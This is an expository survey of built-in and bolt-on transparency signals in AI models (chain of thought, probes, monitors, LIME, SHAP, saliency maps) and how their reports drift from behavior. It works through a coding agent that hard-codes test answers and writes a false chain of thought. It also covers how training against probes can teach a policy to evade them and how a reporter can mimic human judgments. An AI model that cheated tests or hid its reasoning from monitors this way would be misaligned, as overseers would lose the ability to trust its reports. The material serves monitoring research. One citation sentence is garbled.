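# Built-in and Bolt-on Transparency in AI Models, and When Reports Drift from Behavior

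## What a transparency signal is and where it attaches to a model

A transparency signal is an output or reading that people use to learn what an AI model is doing, why it is doing it, or how sure it is. Examples include the reasoning a chatbot writes before its answer, a confidence percentage next to a diagnosis, a heat map over the words that influenced a classifier, and the reading from a detector connected to a network's internal state. We call any such signal a report. A report is built-in if the model itself produces it and bolt-on if something added to the model computes it. Either kind can stop matching the model's behavior. Drift is a mismatch that grows, typically as training continues. People have opposite intuitions about which kind drifts more easily, partly because the two labels combine several different properties.

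### The model and the things that read it

A trained model maps inputs to outputs and actions, and researchers call this mapping the policy. In a language model, the input is the text so far. Each layer of the network computes a set of numbers called activations, and a final component called a head turns the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers can attach a second head to the same activations, such as one that outputs a confidence score.

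After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program or a person scores the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A task reward is a score for the outcome alone, such as whether code passes its tests.

Reasoning models learn to write a chain of thought (CoT), the text that comes before the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares this text to activations because, under a pure task reward, it isn't scored directly and changes only through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. It can therefore contain things that a scored output would not, such as an open plan to cheat. On hard tasks the model may also need the text. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier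 systems at the time, information can flow from later layers back to earlier ones only through tokens already written, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the CoT. Reasoning that the model needs in this sense is called load-bearing. On easier tasks a model may write out its reasoning from habit, and the text need not include the reasoning that determined the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that frontier models can increasingly reason without a CoT, so the boundary between the two cases is shifting.

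The most common bolt-on devices are probes, monitors and post-hoc explainers. To build a probe, a researcher freezes the model, collects its activations on many inputs and trains a small classifier to read some property from them (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, *Towards Transparent AI*, 2025). A monitor is a separate model that reviews the first one's work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor and have it read the agent's actions, its CoT, or both. A monitor that reads a CoT is thus a bolt-on device that relies on a built-in signal, and it inherits any flaws in that text.

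A post-hoc explainer works on a finished model. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the original model's behavior around a single prediction, then uses it to estimate how much each word contributed. SHAP does something similar using Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a total among contributors. Both are feature-attribution methods, meaning they score parts of the input by their influence on the output. These scores can mislead, and Palikhe and colleagues point out, for instance, that LIME's scores need not add up to the model's actual output.

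### What it takes for a report to be good

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two virtues that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's decision. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking maps, catch more of the model's errors and do better at their task, though every single map would be false. So neither human approval nor human performance can establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is a "unicorn", because any explanation short of the full computation loses information, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness by model, task and kind of input. How to measure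 those degrees is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)

, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models.

Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A CoT that leaves out most of the computation but reveals that the model is cheating is partly unfaithful but still monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also allows for monitoring through actions or activations, not just text,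 though the company has so far also relied on CoT.

A model's confidence reports are calibrated if they match its observed accuracy, so that answers given at 0.9 are right nine times in ten. One way to train for calibration is to penalize the model using the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If the event happens with frequency q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when the model reports p = q. But a calibrated model's reports may not help an observer pick out its wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same score. To measure how well scores separate the two, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a correct answer)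 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

### Three questions behind the two labels

Asking whether a report is built-in or bolt-on combines three separate questions. Where is the report computed? Does the action depend on it, meaning that a different report would have led to a different action? Which training signal reaches it? The third question is about the training path, the route by which a reward or a loss (an error score that training reduces) reaches the parameters that produce the report. The answers differ considerably across seven common designs.

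| Design | Where is the report computed? | Does the action depend on it? | Which training signal reaches it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | In the policy, as text before the answer | Yes where the reasoning is load-bearing; otherwise perhaps not | The task reward, by way of the answer, and any score on the text itself |
| Stated confidence | In the policy, as text, usually after the answer | Usually not | Any reward on the whole output; a calibration score if developers add one |
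| Token readout (a number computed directly from the output probabilities) | In the policy's ordinary output head | Yes, because software draws the answer from the same probabilities | Everything that trains the policy's answers |
| Separate confidence head | In an extra head on the policy's activations | No, unless a rule withholds low-confidence answers | Its own loss, from records of right and wrong answers; policy training also shifts the activations under it |
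| Activation probe | In a classifier outside the policy | No, unless an alarm blocks the action | Its own labels; policy training also shifts the activations it reads |
| Feature-attribution explainer | In a separate procedure, after the prediction | No | None from the policy's training; some methods fit a small model to the policy's outputs |
| Concept bottleneck (a network that scores named concepts and decides from those scores) | In a middle layer of the policy | Yes, by construction | Concept labels and the task loss |

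A CoT and a stated confidence are both built-in, but the CoT can influence the answer, while a confidence written after the answer cannot. A confidence head and a probe use nearly the same machinery. In practice, the difference is often that the head's loss also adjusts the underlying network, so training the report changes the policy too. This is an example of spillover, where training aimed at one thing changes another because both use the same weights or the same text. Developers can try to limit spillover with separate credit, which means scoring the report and the answer differently and applying each score only to its own part of the output.

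One recent design fits neither label. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the usual user and assistant roles. The observer runs on the assistant's own weights and answers questions about what the assistant did or would do, but its reward depends only on accuracy. In part of the training, it gives a probability that the assistant will show some behavior, and its reward is a Brier score comparing that probability with how often the assistant actually shows the behavior. The observer is built-in by location, but its training signal makes it look more like a probe.

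The experiment also varied these properties one at a time. On five tests, including detecting flattery, lies under pressure and cheating on code, the observer reached a mean AUROC of 0.907. Similar training applied to the assistant in the first person, without the separate role, gave 0.877. Two larger outside models, trained on the same data but without the shared weights, scored 0.684 and 0.647. Sharing weights appears to help a lot, but part of the gap may come from what the fine-tuning did to the outside models, since an outside model with no such training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. Here the spillover from training the observer was helpful, as every rival method of monitoring the assistant worked better on average afterward.

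### A coding agent that can cheat

A coding agent rewarded for passing a set of visible tests can solve the problem, or it can write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, calls the second approach visible-test overfitting. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, gives the agent a folder with the problem, a solution template, some test cases and a script that runs them. It holds back a random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, and the agent does not know they exist.

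Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and the visible tests try n = 3, 10 and 25. An honest solution computes primes, while a hard-coded one looks up the answers 5, 29 and 97 in a small table. Both pass and earn the full reward. An auditor can tell them apart by looking for constants that match the expected values, or by changing the input slightly. At n = 26, for example, the honest function returns 101, but the lookup table has no entry. *TestJack* (2026) includes both checks in its guidance for auditing coding benchmarks.

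An agent's chain of thought (CoT) can report whether the agent wrote a method for finding primes or a lookup table. If the agent submits a lookup table, a matching CoT contains something like "the search is too slow, so I'll return the three expected values." A mismatched CoT works carefully through a method for finding primes, even though the submitted file contains the lookup table.

An agent's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its code will pass on fresh inputs. If the code is a lookup table, the correct probability is close to zero, and 0.95 is badly off. If the code is an honest attempt, a single failure after a high stated probability may be bad luck, so an observer has to compare many stated probabilities with results. If submissions marked 0.95 pass the hidden tests only 60% of the time, the agent is overconfident.

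A probe for hard-coding should read high on the lookup table and low on the honest function. Further training may change how the policy represents the shortcut, so that the reading falls even though the policy still writes lookup tables. Or the probe may have learned the wrong property from the start, and read high on honest code because the task description discusses cheating. Lie detectors have a similar problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that probes on Llama-3.3-70B separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, yet partly responded to scenarios that were merely about deception.

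A single mismatch is an error, while drift is a trend over training. Suppose one saved copy of the agent admits to the shortcut in 90 of every 100 hard-coded submissions, and a copy from later in training admits to it in 40. The visible tests would not detect the change because they score only the code. This example shows optimization room, which is the freedom training has to change either the report or the behavior without changing the other.

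### Two opposed intuitions

The case for built-in signals starts from the idea that a report tied to the model's actions cannot drift far from them. If the agent needs its written reasoning to find the answer, false reasoning should lead to wrong answers, so the task reward discourages drift. The task reward doesn't constrain a bolt-on report this way, because the policy would act the same if the probe were broken or the explainer's output were nonsense.

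Rudin made an older form of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). Rudin argued that explaining a black box after the fact means building a second model to imitate the first. The second model must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, and users cannot tell which cases those are. Even a close imitation may rely on different factors from the original. For example, a rule about race may closely approximate a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, because race is correlated with both in the data. The rule would then wrongly suggest that the model uses race. Rudin recommended models simple enough to need no separate explanation. One such model has three rules about age and past crimes, and predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS,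 a commercial system that takes more than 130 factors.

Rudin's argument favors reports from which the decision actually follows, as it does from a short list of rules, so it supports less about language models than it may seem to. A free-running CoT is built-in by location, but the decision follows from it only when the reasoning is load-bearing. Jacovi and Goldberg warned early on that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test like any other. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) criticizes both camps and gives the example of attention weights, which appeared to show which words a network relied on. The layers underneath could already have mixed the words together, so a high weight on one position need not mean that the word there mattered.

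The opposing argument is that anything that trains the policy can also affect a built-in report. If developers penalize the coding agent whenever its CoT admits to hard-coding, the agent can avoid the penalty by solving the problem or by leaving out the admission, and leaving it out may well be easier. Even with no penalty on the text, Korbak and colleagues note, training for final outputs that look good can also push the CoT to look good, because the same weights produce both. By contrast, training doesn't reward the policy for fooling a probe that nobody uses as a reward.

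Bolt-on devices can also detect information that the model doesn't report. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers either interfered with the internal computation of eight open-weight models or pretended to, then asked the models which had happened. The models' answers were no better than guessing, but probes on the same activations detected the interference with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, where chance was 50%. A model fine-tuned for this kind of question scored an AUROC of almost 1, so the ordinary models failed because they lacked that training. Training for accuracy can therefore greatly improve a built-in report.

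## Theory: when a report and the behavior can come apart

Either intuition can be right, depending on how much a false report lowers the model's reward. A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the coding agent that has to return the nth prime earns an average reward of 0.6 for an honest attempt, because its code sometimes fails the visible tests. Hard-coding the expected answers always passes and earns 1.0. Developers also read the agent's report of what it did and subtract 0.7 if the agent admits to hard-coding.

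| Behavior | Report | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | No hard-coding | 0.6 |
| Hard-coding | Admits hard-coding | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Hard-coding | No hard-coding (false) | 1.0 − c |

Here c is the amount by which a false report lowers the success of hard-coding. If the report has to match the behavior, the last row isn't available, and honesty scores higher, 0.6 to 0.3. If the behavior doesn't constrain the report at all, c is zero, and hard-coding with a false report scores highest, at 1.0. Hard-coding with a false report beats honesty only when 1.0 − c is more than 0.6, that is, when c is below 0.4.

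In effect, c sets how much the agent's behavior suffers when it uses its optimization room. At c = 0, the agent can swap one report for another and submit exactly the same code. As c grows, a false report increasingly spoils the behavior it hides. Reasoning that the agent needs to carry out the behavior has a high c, so the protection is best for misbehavior that is difficult to carry out. But copying three expected values out of a prompt takes almost no reasoning, so an agent could probably write a page about searching for primes and still submit the lookup table.

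Raising the penalty from 0.7 to 7 leaves the threshold for c at 0.4, because an agent that hard-codes and reports falsely never incurs the penalty. A more capable agent would have a lower threshold. If honest attempts earned 0.9, hard-coding with a false report would earn more only when c was below 0.1. With no penalty, admitted hard-coding earns the full 1.0, so a false report gains nothing, and any positive c makes it worse than admitting. If c is also zero, both reports earn the same reward, so training could change the report but has no pressure to do so.

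### How much reasoning can reveal

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) works out what a monitor could in principle learn from a CoT. The paper's theoretical model has four variables: the prompt X, the written reasoning Z, the final output O and an attribute Y the monitor looks for, such as hard-coding. The prompt shapes the reasoning, the prompt and the reasoning produce the output, and the attribute depends only on the output and possibly the prompt.

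The central quantity is the conditional mutual information I(Y;Z|X), the average amount that the reasoning reveals about the attribute to someone who has already read the prompt. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin flip carries about 0.69 nats, or one bit. Anwar and colleagues then define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

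0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X)).

For example, if the reasoning contains 0.02 nats of information about hard-coding, the bound is √0.04 = 0.2, so reading the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy.

An ideal monitor always picks the most likely label, so its accuracy is the average of the highest probability it assigns. Reading the reasoning changes these probabilities, and the highest one can't rise by more than the total change across all labels. Pinsker's inequality limits that total change to √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The average of D over prompts and reasoning is I(Y;Z|X), and because the square root is a concave function, the average gain in accuracy is at most √(2I(Y;Z|X)). The lower bound is zero because an ideal monitor can always ignore text that doesn't help.

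The bound can be tightened. The other labels lose whatever probability one label gains, so a single label can account for at most half of the total change. This lowers the limit to √(I/2), or 10 points in the example, and a monitor can come very close to it. Suppose half of all submissions are hard-coded, and the reasoning shifts the probability of hard-coding to either 60% or 40%. The reasoning then carries about 0.02 nats of information and raises the monitor's best accuracy from 50% to 60%.

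A monitor needs much more information from a model's reasoning to be highly accurate than to be moderately accurate. For an attribute that has a 50% chance of being present given the prompt, Anwar and colleagues calculate that a monitor needs at least 0.119 bits from the reasoning to be right 70% of the time, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. If training makes a model's reasoning slightly vaguer, a monitor could therefore still be fairly accurate, but perhaps not accurate enough for developers to trust it with rare and serious cases.

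### Informative reasoning that leaves out the important part

It would be convenient if reasoning that matters for the answer were automatically useful to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues show that it need not be, by splitting the information that reasoning carries about the output into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X).

One part is what the reasoning (Z) reveals about the attribute (Y), and the other is what it reveals about the output (O) once the attribute is known. The equation follows from expanding the information that Z carries about O and Y jointly in two orders. One of the four resulting terms is zero because the output and the prompt already contain everything the reasoning could reveal about the attribute.

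An agent might pick among four programs with equal probability. Two perform a real search and two use a hard-coded lookup table, and one of each kind has comments. Reasoning that reveals only whether the code will have comments gives one bit of information about the output. Reasoning that reveals only whether the agent will use a table also gives one bit, but only this second bit concerns hard-coding. A measure of how well the reasoning predicts the output would give both the same score.

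When a task requires written reasoning, I(O;Z|X) must be positive. A positive value is necessary for any uplift but not sufficient, and it doesn't show that the reasoning helped produce the answer. Anwar and colleagues point out that the value would also be positive if the CoT rationalized an answer the model had already settled on, or quoted parts of the output.

Mutual information also doesn't measure honesty. Suppose the agent describes an elaborate prime search only when it is about to submit a lookup table, and writes something shorter when it is about to do honest work. Every elaborate description is false and would mislead an ordinary reader, but an ideal monitor that knows this habit could use the descriptions to catch every case.

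### Where real monitors lose accuracy

Real monitors lack information about how the policy usually behaves, and they may fail to recognize hard-coding. Anwar and colleagues treat these as separate errors. The information gap is the KL divergence between the distribution of outputs the policy produces after a given piece of reasoning and the distribution the monitor predicts. The gap is large if the reasoning describes a prime search and the monitor predicts one, but the policy writes a table. The elicitation error compares the correct label for an output with the label the monitor would give it. A monitor makes this error if it correctly predicts a three-entry table but labels it as sensible caching. If ε is the sum of the two errors, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal.

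If the policy monitors itself, the information gap disappears, because its predictions about what it will do next come from the same distribution as its actions. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Anwar and colleagues, that a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning was its own best monitor. But the elicitation error remains. The policy may misunderstand what counts as hard-coding, or it may foresee the table and still give the wrong answer when asked about it.

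The result is also narrower than the phrase "self-monitoring" suggests. It applies when the monitor uses the policy's own distribution to predict the output, for example by sampling continuations from the reasoning and labeling them. Asking the same model a question in a new conversation doesn't guarantee that, and neither does using an old copy of the policy, since further training can change what the policy does after the same text.

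Which error matters more depends on the model. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current language models, which have limited ability to hide information in their reasoning. They attribute many known failures to this error, such as monitors accepting a misleading rationalization. A stronger monitor or more computation per judgment can reduce it. Developers can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the policy's reasoning together with the outputs that followed.

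Developers can also train the policy to be easier to monitor. If training only adds text to the existing reasoning, and the longer version reveals more about the output, then for an ideal monitor no attribute of the output becomes harder to predict and at least one becomes easier. Anwar and colleagues use this proof to motivate a training reward for reasoning that predicts the output. However, the proof assumes that training only adds text, while real training can delete a revealing sentence and add others that reveal something else. The attribute that becomes easier to predict may also be one that nobody cares about.

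### Three training paths for a probe

The same analysis extends to bolt-on signals. In an appendix, Anwar and colleagues split the model's reasoning into its written text and its internal activations. An ideal monitor that reads both is at least as accurate as one that reads only the text, and more accurate by at most √(2J), where J is the information the activations carry about the attribute beyond what the text gives. This gives some reason to hope that probes can detect what a CoT omits. But the result applies to ideal monitors, and a linear probe is far from ideal because it computes only a weighted sum of the activations, so it can miss information that a more complicated function would find. Whether the probe keeps working as the policy changes depends mainly on how training uses its readings.

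**A frozen probe that training never uses.** The policy gains nothing by fooling this probe, but the probe can still go stale. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how with the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average of a trait across generations. Let s be the probe's reading for an output, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average reading is then

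Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs].

The covariance term, called selection, captures outputs with high or low readings becoming more common. The other term, called transmission, captures the same output getting a different reading because the activations behind it have changed.

Selection and transmission can work against each other. Suppose half of the agent's submissions are hard-coded, and a perfect probe reads 1 on those and 0 on the rest. After some training, 70% are hard-coded, but the activations have shifted and the probe now reads only 0.6 on them. Selection, the increase in hard-coded submissions, adds 0.2 to the average reading, while transmission, the lower reading on those submissions, subtracts 0.28. The average falls from 0.50 to 0.42 even though hard-coding has risen by 20 percentage points. Text does not have this problem, because a sentence that admits to hard-coding is the same sentence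 whichever version of the model wrote it.

In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues removed the transmission term by training only the layers above the one they were reading. The selection term alone then predicted the changes in 15 internal features with a correlation of 0.98. They note that freezing layers may be impractical in real training runs, and recommend checking or recalibrating such detectors during training.

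A developer can make a probe's score part of the reward by running the probe on each attempt and lowering the reward if it detects hard-coding. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses probes in roughly this way to reward a model for correcting or retracting hallucinated statements. The reinforcement learning algorithm receives only a number for each attempt, not information about how changing the activations would have changed that number. It can make honest solutions more common, but it can do the same for hard-coding that the probe misses, if the agent produces any.

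*In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (Byrnes, 2026) initially argued that a suitable design could avoid this. In the paper's simplified model of the brain, rewards train the part that evaluates plans, while the part that holds beliefs learns from prediction errors. An interpretability tool that reads only the beliefs can then influence the reward without creating a gradient that trains the beliefs to evade it. Byrnes later added the correction that if a deceptive plan the tool misses arises by chance, the reward will reinforce it. The reward may also reinforce plans that go only partway, so that the system gradually moves toward the undetected one. A standard language model lacks even the separation between beliefs and plan evaluation, because each update can change the weights that produce the activations the probe reads.

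**A loss that passes gradients through the probe.** The developer can instead add the probe's reading directly to the training loss and differentiate through it. For a linear probe, the reading is w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations and w holds the probe's weights. The gradient with respect to h is w, which gives the direction to push the activations, so training can start lowering the reading without first sampling a case of hard-coding that the probe misses. If h has 4,096 dimensions and the later layers make little use of the direction w, the policy can lower the reading to almost nothing and still write the same lookup tables. In the payoff example, c would then be close to zero. A probe that reads a feature the later layers depend on should be harder to evade in this way.

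In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) argues that even a fragile probe may be good enough in some cases, because gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution. If the task can only be done by breaking the probe, the probe has to be very robust. If a well-behaved solution is also available, breaking the probe only has to be harder than switching to that solution. This is the same comparison as between c and 0.4.

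Nanda is more worried about developers who regularly retrain the probe, say every 100 steps, while training the policy against it. If a frozen probe stops detecting a property, training may only have moved the information to another direction, where a new probe could find it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that retraining probes after optimization often restored similar accuracy. Training against a series of fresh probes pushes the policy to stop representing the property in any form that such a probe can read. Nanda concedes that regular retraining would probably also make the technique more effective at changing behavior.

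People disagree about whether it's safer to keep gradients out of the probe. Nanda expects using the probe as a reward, without gradients through it, to be less of a concern, but doesn't know how much harder the probe becomes to break. Someone replying to Nanda's post guesses the opposite, that gradients through one probe will mostly break that probe, while reinforcement learning could teach the model to think in ways that many probes miss. Theory can't settle this, because the two methods can produce many of the same trained models and differ mainly in how training reaches them.

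### A reporter that learns what people would believe

A probe or a head needs training labels, and people can only supply labels for things they can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, built a thought experiment about this problem. An AI system called SmartVault guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might protect the diamond, while others might let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

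The obvious remedy is to add a second head, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers train it on scenarios simple enough that people are confident of the answers, and hope it will also answer correctly when people don't know the answer.

At least two reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. People are right about the training scenarios, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when the answer is needed. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is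 gone, while the human simulator reports that it's safe.

Errors in the labels make this problem worse. If people mislabel 1% of the training scenarios, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator answers those scenarios correctly and is marked wrong. Training would then slightly favor the human simulator, even though its answers are less truthful.

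The same problem could arise with the coding agent. Suppose auditors label its submissions by looking for the expected answers among the constants in the code, and a developer trains a probe on those labels. The probe may learn to detect hard-coding or only code that an auditor would call hard-coded. A quadratic formula through the three visible points would distinguish the two. It returns 5, 29 and 97 for n = 3, 10 and 25 without a lookup table, but gives about 102.3 for n = 26, where the correct answer is 101. An auditor who checks only for matching constants would pass it, and so would a probe that had learned to imitate the auditor.

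Rewarding reporters whose answers respond to changes in the predictor's internal state doesn't necessarily rule out the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations consistent with the footage. Its answers vary with the state, as the reward requires, but aren't based on what the state represents.

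Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases, so their counterexamples only have to be plausible. They think it quite possible that a reporter trained on easy questions would generalize honestly, since the predictor has already modeled the scene and translating that model may be the most natural way to answer. But equal loss doesn't guarantee honesty. The reporter has access to the predictor's whole internal state, so the problem isn't missing information. For a mismatch to appear, it is enough that the system starts choosing plans that people can't follow, even without further training.

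### What the analysis leaves out

Anwar and colleagues assume that the attribute depends only on the output and the prompt. This holds for hard-coding, which is visible in the code, but not for motives or for whether the model suspects it is being tested. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to such cases.

Suppose the agent always submits the same honest program, but half the time it does so only because it suspects a test, and its CoT mentions this whenever it is true. The output never varies, so the CoT carries no information about it and I(O;Z|X) is zero, but the CoT still carries a full bit about the motive. The supposedly necessary condition is therefore not necessary here, because the term that dropped out of the earlier equation, I(Y;Z|O,X), is no longer zero. A developer who relied on I(O;Z|X) to measure monitorability would discard this CoT, even though it reveals the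 motive, which is what an auditor of deceptive models most wants to know.

Making the attribute depend on the output also means that an ideal monitor that reads the output is always at least as accurate as one that reads the reasoning, so there is no reason to read the reasoning after the model has answered. Anwar and colleagues respond that real monitors have limited abilities, and that a plain statement of a plan can be easier to use than a thousand lines of code containing the same information. Ordinary mutual information ignores this difference and counts an encrypted confession as much as a readable one.

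The larger omission is how training finds a solution. The payoff table shows that hard-coding with a clean report can earn the most reward, but reinforcement learning only strengthens behavior that the agent actually produces. If this combination appears once in a million attempts and the whole run contains 100,000, it will probably never occur, so its high reward will have no effect. Likewise, in a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no output displayed could not increase, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. Partial evasions make the search easier, as in Byrnes's correction, because an agent that leaves out one incriminating sentence is already partway to a clean report.

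*Physics of RL* gives some idea of what a theory of the search might look like. It presents a toy model of a related problem, which is when training will select reasoning about how to get reward over other behavior that scores just as well. In the model, this depends on how likely such reasoning was at the start and how varied the training tasks are, and enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. It is unknown whether false reports follow a similar pattern.

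For now, the outcome of training can depend on chance. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a suggested answer. When the suggestions were right 75% of the time, two of three otherwise matched runs produced models that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, but the third did not.

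## Post-hoc explanations tested against what the model does

Tests on finished models check whether a report fits the model, regardless of how training produced the report. Researchers developed many of the early tests for post-hoc explainers, which might seem safe from drift because they take their evidence directly from the model's behavior.

### How a surrogate explainer works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a method that can explain any classifier. For a text, it works as follows:

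1. Mark each word of the input as present.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting random sets of words.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Pick a small number of words and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which of those words are present. Its coefficients are the explanation.

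Suppose a sentiment classifier reads the phrase "not good" and gives these probabilities that the review is positive:

| Words present | Classifier's output | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| not, good | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.65 |

If all four copies have equal weight, the best linear fit starts at 0.65, adds 0.10 for "good" and subtracts 0.50 for "not". The resulting explanation is that "not" counts heavily against the review and "good" slightly in its favor. This is roughly right, but the fit misses the actual output by 0.15, because a linear model can't represent one word reversing the effect of another.

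SHAP instead adds the words one at a time and averages each word's effect over every possible order. "Good" raises the probability by 0.40 when added first and lowers it by 0.20 when added after "not", for an average of 0.10. The same calculation gives −0.50 for "not". In this small case the scores equal LIME's, but they also add up exactly to the change from 0.50 for the empty input to 0.10 for the full phrase. A text of 20 words has over a million subsets, so practical versions of SHAP sample some of them. A common version then fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. Palikhe and colleagues point out that it's also unclear what should replace a removed word.

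Both methods use only the model's outputs. A classifier that applies a rule about negation and one that looks up four stored numbers would get identical explanations if their outputs matched. Likewise, an explainer that queried the coding agent's program only on the visible tests couldn't tell a prime search from a lookup table. Other inputs would reveal that the two programs behave differently, but not how either one works.

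LIME fits a new linear model for each explanation, so it doesn't become outdated the way a frozen probe can. If training changes the outputs near some input, a new explanation should reflect that change as far as a linear fit allows, but it won't reflect a change in the mechanism that leaves those outputs the same.

An account of behavior can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on message-header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

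Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that choosing the copies at random also introduces uncertainty. The methods are still used, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes recent adaptations for models that generate text.

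### Saliency maps and randomized weights

A saliency map colors the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. Many saliency methods use the classifier's internal computation, for example by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Their explanations ought therefore to match how the classifier works more closely than LIME's do.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each step. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps, and those from Guided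 GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the learned weights in several blocks of layers were replaced with random ones. But the rank correlation between the scores before and after randomization, with their signs kept, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that someone looking at the pictures would have missed.

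In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized over 95% of them. Such a network has not learned what distinguishes a zero from other digits, yet Guided BackProp still marked most of the zero as relevant. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing the original randomization check. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the region the map should highlight was known. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version. Researchers still run the original check on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance,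 reports that its maps bore little resemblance to the originals after randomization.

Passing the test shows only that a map doesn't ignore the network's weights. Even a map that depends on every weight could highlight the wrong pixels.

### The dispute over attention weights

An attention layer assigns each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the words' internal representations. The model's prediction therefore depends on these attention weights, and people often displayed them as an explanation.

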